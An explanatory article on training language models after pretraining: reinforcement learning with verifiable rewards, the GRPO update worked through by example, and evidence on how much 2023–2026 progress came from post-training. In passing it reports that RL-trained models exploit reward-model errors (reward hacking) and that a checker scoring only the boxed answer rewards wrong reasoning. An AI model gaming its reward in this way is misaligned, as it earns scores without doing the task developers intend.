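# Improving AI models after pretraining by training them on checkable challenges

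## What post-training is and how models learn from checked attempts

Post-training is all the training a large language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn a system that continues documents into one that answers questions and completes tasks. In one form that has grown especially fast since 2024, developers give the model large numbers of hard problems whose answers a computer can check, let it attempt each problem several times, score the attempts automatically, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely.

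### What pretraining leaves unfinished

Pretraining is the first stage of training, and it produces a base model. The model receives a very large body of text and code, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes as plain web pages and e-books.

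A base model holds a lot of knowledge, but it is trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation is often not a solution. After a textbook exercise, for example, the most likely next text may be the next exercise. When the model does write a solution, it imitates the whole range of solutions that people post online, including hasty and wrong ones. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case in which GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples in its prompt. Base models have improved enormously since then, but the same gap between knowledge and performance appears on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at the start of its reinforcement learning.

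Because the base model starts at 15.6% rather than zero, later training has some correct solutions to select from. Guo and colleagues point out that the pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model can already produce plausible solutions.

### Three kinds of post-training

Nathan Lambert heads the research organisation Trillium Labs and has worked on several openly documented models. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These methods differ mainly in the signal that determines how the model changes.

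In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model to predict the next token, now only on those responses. The model quickly learns to answer in the expected form. But good examples take a lot of labour to produce, and the model learns to imitate whatever the writer put down. Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking that a model would benefit from seeing.

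Learning from preferences takes less work from people, who only have to say which of two responses is better. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, called a reward model, on these comparisons. It predicts how much people would like a given response, and its score becomes the training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The method suits requests such as "explain opportunity cost", where some answers are better than others but no single answer is correct. The comparisons can also come from a model. For the helpfulness part of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek had its own earlier model judge each pair of responses four times, and trained its reward model on 66,000 such pairs.

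RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave a response 10 points if the program found it correct and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the program compares the last number in the response with the stored answer. For an instruction like "write exactly three paragraphs", a small function checks whether the response follows it. The score therefore applies to the whole attempt and doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. RLVR also needs no example solutions. *Tülu 3* used 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 354,192 preference comparisons, but only about 30,000 checkable prompts for RLVR.

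Developers preferred to score attempts with a program rather than a reward model because a reward model is a neural network and makes errors. Guo and colleagues observed that models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning tend to exploit those errors. Retraining the reward model also takes compute and complicates the process. In the Tülu 3 experiments, adding a reward model's scores to the program's scores gave noisier and generally worse results than using the program's scores alone.

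In *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the clean split between RLHF and RLVR a teaching device, because developers now mix several kinds of reward in one training run, including scores that another model assigns using written criteria.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates RLVR with the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which add up to 77. The developer stores the question with the answer, 77, and a short checking program. The scores below are invented, but the number of attempts per question matches DeepSeek's practice.

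Training begins by drawing the question from a pool and giving it to the model. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible outputs. The model picks each token at random according to these probabilities, so sixteen attempts at the same question can produce sixteen different texts. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. Suppose that in six rollouts the model lists the right primes and gets 77. In four it counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, in three it omits 19 and gets 58, and in the remaining three it makes a mistake in the addition.

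The verifier is whatever scores a rollout, which here is the checking program. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, so the program can find it with a simple text search. It gives six rollouts a reward of 1 and ten a reward of 0. It checks nothing before the box, so a rollout that counted 9 as a prime and left out 2 and 7 would still end in 77 and get a reward of 1.

The training algorithm then compares each rollout's reward with the average, which is 6/16, or 0.375. Correct rollouts score above the average and wrong ones below it. The algorithm calculates how each weight affects the probability of the tokens in these rollouts, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody tells the model that 1 is not a prime, but only failed rollouts start the list at 1, so over many such updates the model gradually does this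 less often. The updated model then attempts the next question.

A real run uses many questions in each update. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The run made 10,400 updates, with about 5.3 million rollouts in total, and went through its pool of questions 1.6 times. Other runs go through a small pool far more often; Lambert mentions hundreds or even thousands of passes. He finds it remarkable that the improvement carries over to questions the model has never seen, and to some other subjects.

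If all sixteen rollouts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally. According to Lambert, several sources suggest that this kind of training only became workable with base models from about 2024 onwards, and this requirement is probably part of the reason.

A verifier checks a program by running it. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier tests whether the function returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. Many different programs pass these tests, and all of them earn the reward. Longer tasks also require an environment, which packages the task with the files, tools and simulated software that the model needs, and with the verifier that scores the outcome. Rollouts in these environments can be very long. Lambert's talk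 reproduces measurements from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, in which the median rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn on a mathematics or science problem, and 93 minutes and 249 turns on a software engineering task.

Because models answer differently each time, researchers also need a way to report success over several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c out of n recorded attempts were correct, the estimate is

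pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. For the prime-number question, pass@1 is 37.5% and pass@4 is about 88%. It is tempting to calculate pass@4 directly from the success rate, as 1 − 0.625⁴, but that gives 85%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently comes out too low. The distance between pass@1 and pass@k is a rough measure of how much a model could gain just by doing reliably what it already does occasionally.

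### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Training a model on its own correct solutions is older than the term RLVR. Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for thousands of problems. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of additions right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning.

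This loop gave no training signal for problems the model never solved. For those problems, STaR showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that led there, and then deleted the hint before training. STaR discarded the model's wrong attempts, whereas the update in the prime-number example uses them to make similar mistakes less likely.

For the next two years, InstructGPT's approach of training on human preferences was better known. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an additional network to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn. That network is usually about as large as the policy, so it greatly increases the memory and computation needed. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not need the additional network. Its baseline is the average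 reward of several answers to the same question, like the 0.375 in the example above.

OpenAI brought reinforcement learning for reasoning to wide attention in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance rose consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little explicit information about how the training worked, and that observers suspected that step-by-step examples written by people played a role.

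Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR two months later. Lambert recalls that the team first thought of "RL with ground truth rewards", but "verifiable" fitted better because a test can confirm that a program works even when there is no single correct program. The early gains were modest. RLVR raised the scores of the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a harder collection. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve.

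DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, relied much more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and the model began to check and revise its own reasoning without having been given examples of this. But its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek combined all three methods for R1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand example conversations, ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, fine-tuned again on a broader set of responses, and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of those steps, because using them for longer risked teaching the model to score well with the reward model instead of doing better work. DeepSeek released the model's weights and described its method,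 and other developers soon adopted similar recipes.

Lambert's talk condenses these years into four recipes. In 2022 and 2023 developers followed InstructGPT, starting with supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then running reinforcement learning against it. In 2024 developers added more stages for models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3, and RLVR came into use as another stage. In 2025, after R1, large-scale reinforcement learning became the most important part. In 2026 the recipes split up again, as developers trained many specialist models and merged them into one. He thinks the recipe has changed more in the last year than in the three years before it.

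### The claim about where progress comes from

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. In his textbook, Lambert now describes reinforcement learning as an essential part of frontier training, and in his talk he cites an estimate that post-training takes most of the compute at leading laboratories. Many people in the field go further and conclude that recent gains in mathematics, coding and agent work come mainly from post-training, and that pretraining is no longer the main source of progress. Lambert leaves open whether reinforcement learning discovers new capabilities or brings out what the model already learned in pretraining, and how far it can go without better pretraining data.

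## How much recent progress comes from post-training

Researchers can test the claim about post-training by looking at how developers divide their compute, how much a model improves between releases that share a base model, and how fast base models get better at predicting text. For 2023 to 2025, the results mostly support the claim, at least for OpenAI. In 2026, base models began to improve quickly again, and the claim fits that year much less well.

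### Where the compute goes

According to DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute it had spent pretraining the base model. Larger developers soon went well beyond this. OpenAI reported using more than ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, and xAI reported a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

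The effect of a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute depends on where it starts. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold rise would bring that to 37.5%, and a second would bring it to almost four times the pretraining compute. Growth at this pace can't go on for long. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining by Grok 4. If so, the faster growth at that time in the length of tasks models could complete may have been a one-time effect, which would move the longer trend forward by less than a year.

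The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. These are outside estimates, and the late-2026 figures are presumably part forecast. Anthropic's own accounts aren't detailed enough to check them. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

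What counts as pretraining also matters. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure of 67% for pretraining in early 2024, unless the figure includes pretraining experiments as well as the runs that produced finished models.

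Pretraining compute can hold steady or grow even as its share of the total falls. If the share drops from 67% to 7%, total compute has to grow about 9.6 times for the amount used in pretraining to stay the same. Epoch puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at roughly three times that of 2025, and Anthropic's spending almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At threefold growth a year, a 9.6-fold increase would take about two years. So even if SemiAnalysis is right about the shares, the two companies may be using as much compute for pretraining as in early 2024, or somewhat more, while their post-training compute would have grown about a hundredfold.

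Scale AI, which supplies training data, has noticed the same shift. Chetan Rane, a product head there, said in an interview that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, February 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale AI sells reinforcement learning environments, so it has an interest in the trend. Its figure also describes the jobs that customers order from it, and pretraining requires little of that kind of labour, however much compute it uses.

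Even an exact split of compute between stages would not show how much each contributed to the gains. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% with only 3.75% of the compute. The resources a stage needs also depend a lot on how it works. In reinforcement learning, producing the attempts can take most of the time. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites a study in which these attempts, called rollouts, took more than 70% of the training time.

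Developers can also pretrain a base model once and post-train it for several releases, each of which then adds to the post-training total but not to the pretraining total. When they allocate additional chips, they consider where the next million GPU-hours will help most. Post-training can be the better use of those hours today even if pretraining produced most of the model's current capability.

### Releases that share a base model

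If two releases start from the same base model, pretraining can't explain the difference between them. ChinaTalk used this reasoning in November 2026 to argue that post-training alone accounted for the improvements from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. It said the same of every new release within a single generation of models.

ChinaTalk gives no measurements of the base models, but OpenAI published the pretraining loss of each one that same month. This loss is a model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. Lower is better, and two releases from one base model have the same loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 on this measure, that the loss started to improve with GPT-5.3, and that GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4.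 OpenAI must therefore have changed or retrained its base model within the GPT-5 generation, so ChinaTalk's general rule is wrong. Anyone who used that rule to compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 would credit post-training with some gains that came from pretraining. ChinaTalk could still be right about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's data don't cover the Claude models.

Older OpenAI models make a better test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December 2026 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He then set the losses of several models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*,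 reported these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than the others, but it beat GPT-4o by only 10 points and scored below o1. Kaplan found the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses were almost identical while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

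If pretraining got no better as measured by loss, and the finished model got much better, the gain has to come from something else. This conclusion hardly depends on whether the two models have the same base. Equal loss doesn't prove that they do, because different base models can be equally good at predicting a given text.

The 22-point gain comes from both better training and longer answers. With their long chains of thought, o1 and o3 use much more compute per question than GPT-4o does. Post-training taught them to use this extra compute well, but without the extra compute they would have scored lower.

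Not all post-training is reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk compares two recent models from developers outside the United States. Mistral Large 4 got most of its gains on various benchmarks from reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning seems to have contributed more to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers may do more distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In that case, part of the gain comes indirectly from the stronger model's reinforcement learning.

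### How well base models predict text

OpenAI's figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's measurements as a first step.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. If that probability is 40%, the error for this token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors over a whole text of N tokens:

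log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric average), GPT-4 about 40%, and a model at 0.8 about 45%. Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model at about 0.76.

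The loss dropped from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then barely changed for more than two years, with GPT-4.5 the only real exception. GPT-4o and o3 were within about 0.01 of GPT-4, and Mowshowitz sees little difference even at GPT-5.2. The loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measured the change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in about seven weeks as it previously made in a year. The plot also includes an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of the fit.

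METR's factor of seven is a rough ratio between two rates of loss reduction. The steeper line covers less than a year. The flatter one includes the early drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it overstates how fast the loss fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models also did not necessarily become more capable seven times as fast, because equal reductions in loss need not bring equal gains in ability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown minimum.

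There are also objections to the data. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set makes tiny differences unreliable, such as the 0.002 between o1 and o3, but it is a less convincing explanation for a fall of more than 0.1, especially as all the models predicted the same text. The choice of code may matter more, because a developer who adds more code to the pretraining data will probably get a lower loss on code without an equal improvement elsewhere. Pachocki says he chose this set because OpenAI relies on it most today, and concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

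Another objection, which Mowshowitz reports, is that the plot may not correct for a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is the average error per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a file has 300 tokens and the model's average error is 0.91, for a total of 273. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 285 longer tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the average rises to 0.96. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

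Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Other developers could help settle this by publishing similar data. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic also falls over time, but developers use different test texts and training data, so nobody can yet compare the two curves point by point.

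### 2023 to 2025

While OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, its models and those of its competitors improved faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Anthropic developed its own version, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

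Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so reasoning models can't have caused an acceleration in April. However, the estimate depends on a limited number of record-setting models, and the true break may well have come later. A separate Epoch analysis starting in September 2024 found that the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

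The difference of 8 points, more than half of all progress, probably overstates the contribution of reasoning training. Once reasoning models worked, developers had less reason to put their best efforts into other models, so the 6 points may understate what those models could have achieved. But non-reasoning models go through post-training too, so the comparison may also understate how much progress comes from post-training as a whole.

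Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason to be cautious about the cause. Within a few months, developers increased inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer), used more reinforcement learning, and had their models write out reasoning. Because these changes happened together, overall scores can't separate their effects. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task. If so, the exception supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere.

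Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The evidence for this is fairly strong, including the near-constant loss and the large gap between GPT-4o and o3. There is less evidence for other developers, though Kaplan's three Sonnet models follow the same pattern.

Pretraining still worked, though. Raschka reads OpenAI's plot as evidence that pretraining never reached a plateau, and GPT-4.5 supports his reading, because a larger training run did lower the loss. But OpenAI did not keep scaling up pretraining at the time. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips at OpenAI and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times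 as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), which would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

A constant loss can also hide efficiency gains. If a developer reaches the same loss with a smaller model, the plot stays flat, but each rollout in later reinforcement learning takes less compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show such gains, but OpenAI hasn't published one. Some of what looks like post-training progress in these years may therefore be partly due to better pretraining methods.

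### 2026

Pretraining still appears to be a main source of progress in OpenAI's 2026 models. OpenAI's base models improved more in a few months than in the preceding three years, and Pachocki links the new mathematical results to the better base model. It is unknown how much of the overall improvement comes from the base model, because OpenAI also kept developing its reinforcement learning and has not published a comparison in which only one stage changed.

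The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving out a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden fall in loss. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model codenamed Spud, which appeared in about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and then used the compute it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

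Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. He attributes a smaller part to AI systems that help with the research, though he says they have contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the rapid progress may not last.

Anthropic's progress also sped up, but apparently at a different time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks most of this acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing AI research.

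In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If so, post-training was becoming more important at Anthropic just as pretraining was about to become more important again at OpenAI.

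The size of Anthropic's training runs is compatible with this. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took far less. That is under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed on the old trend, so most of these models did not improve by returning to the old pace of scaling. But better data and algorithms can improve pretraining without more compute, so the figure doesn't show which stage produced the gains.

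### Who gets the credit

Pachocki would object to dividing progress into shares like this. In his view, pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities, and developers then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to elicit them. His main example is GPT-4, whose pretraining gave it the ability to reason productively in a chain of thought. That motivated OpenAI to develop the ability further and build reasoning models. On this account, the gains of 2024 and 2025 appeared only with reinforcement learning, but the potential for them had existed since GPT-4.

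He also concedes that his measure, log-perplexity, misses chain-of-thought reasoning, the largest improvement of the period in which the measure barely changed. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower perplexity at all. Kaplan gives this more weight than Pachocki does, and he describes the second stage differently, as reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

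The two views are closer than they sound, because pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and a strong base model without much reinforcement learning can fall behind models with a weaker base, as GPT-4.5 did. Since each stage makes the other more effective, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Experiments on individual models are needed to determine whether reinforcement learning can also add abilities that the base model lacked. Loss curves can't be used to determine this, because GPT-4o and o1 would have the same loss and very different scores on either view.

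## How one training step turns scored attempts into a better model

Each reinforcement learning step uses a set of rollouts and their rewards to change the model's weights slightly. The usual algorithm for computing the change is GRPO or one of its variants.

### From average reward to a gradient

The aim of the training is to raise the average reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes this objective, in slightly different notation, as

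J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

Here θ is the model's weights. For each question q in the training pool, y is the stored answer and o is a rollout the model writes. R is the verifier's reward, either 1 or 0. E means the average over all questions and the rollouts the model would produce for them. J(θ) is therefore the model's success rate on the training pool.

To raise the success rate J, the algorithm needs its gradient, ∇J, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change J. The verifier's score of 1 or 0 can't supply this directly, because such a change affects how often the model writes a rollout that ends in 77, not whether 77 is the right answer. If π(o | q) is the probability that the model writes rollout o in response to question q, then the success rate on that question is the sum of π(o | q) × R(o, y) over all possible rollouts. Only the probabilities in this sum depend on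 the weights.

Nobody can add up all possible texts, but a standard identity gets around this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the sum into an average over rollouts, which the algorithm can estimate from the few that the model actually writes:

∇J = E[(R(o, y) − b) × ∇ log π(o | q)]

This formula is the policy gradient. For each rollout, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make the rollout more likely, then multiplies that change by the rollout's reward minus b. The rollout becomes more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if its reward is below b.

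The number b is a baseline. It does not change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1, so no update can raise them all at once. But it reduces the noise in an estimate from a few rollouts, and it lets wrong rollouts contribute. With b = 0, a wrong rollout would be multiplied by zero and drop out, as wrong solutions did in STaR.

A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The update therefore has a separate term for each token, and every term is multiplied by the same factor, R − b.

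### GRPO

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of G rollouts for the same question. If their rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

PPO's reward-predicting network requires extra computation, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a reward.

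GRPO also has to deal with rollouts that are slightly out of date. Producing them is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, with one update for each. By the last update, the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote those rollouts. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token:

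ρ = π(token | question and earlier tokens) / π_old(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here π_old is the model that wrote the rollout. A ratio of 1.1 means that the current model is 10% more likely to write this token at this point. For each token, the algorithm then tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2, a token in a correct rollout no longer affects the update once it has become more than 20% more likely, because the expression stops rising. For the same reason, a token in a wrong rollout no longer affects the update once it has become more than 20% less likely.

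Developers choose very different limits. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before clipping takes effect. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, lower values can cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, while higher values may make training unstable.

GRPO averages the expression over the tokens of each rollout and over the group, then subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The penalty for each token is β × (x − log x − 1), where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The part in brackets is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It is about 0.19 for a token that is twice as likely under the current model as under the reference model. DeepSeek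 used a β of 0.04 in DeepSeekMath but only 0.001 for R1-Zero, and it replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Some later recipes drop the penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration.

In its first test, GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test not covered by the training questions. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a reward model instead of a checking program. It made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping did not contribute to these gains.

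In R1-Zero's training, the verifier scores the model's attempts, and GRPO estimates only the baseline. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes GRPO as a technique in which the model scores its own attempts using estimates, which is misleading for R1-Zero.

### Eight rollouts, two correct

Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is

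√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero.

To see the effect on the probabilities, suppose the outcome depends on one decision. The model chooses a correct method with a probability of 25% and a wrong one with 75%, and a single adjustable number, the logarithm of the odds, controls the choice. The policy gradient for that number is

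(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.433

The factors 0.75 and 0.25 are how strongly the two log-probabilities respond to the adjustable number. Both terms are positive because raising the number makes the correct method more likely and the wrong one less likely. With an invented step size of 0.5, the number rises by about 0.22. The correct method's probability rises from 25% to 29.3%, and the wrong method's falls from 75% to 70.7%. If the success rate in every later group exactly matched the model's success rate at that point, sixteen such updates would take the correct method's probability past 90%.

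The ratio for the correct method is now 0.293 / 0.25 = 1.17, still inside a limit of 1.2. A second update from the same eight rollouts would raise the method's probability to about 34% and the ratio to 1.38. In a third update, the correct rollouts would have no effect, but the wrong ones would still count until the wrong method's probability fell below 60%. An update can overshoot the limit because clipping removes a rollout's effect only after the ratio has passed it.

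### Why difficulty matters

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) For a question with success rate p, the probability of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts and a success rate of 1%, this is 0.01⁸ + 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At 50% it is only 0.8%. Larger groups help, but mainly with questions that the model already solves now and then:

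| Success rate | No signal with 8 rollouts | With 16 | With 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
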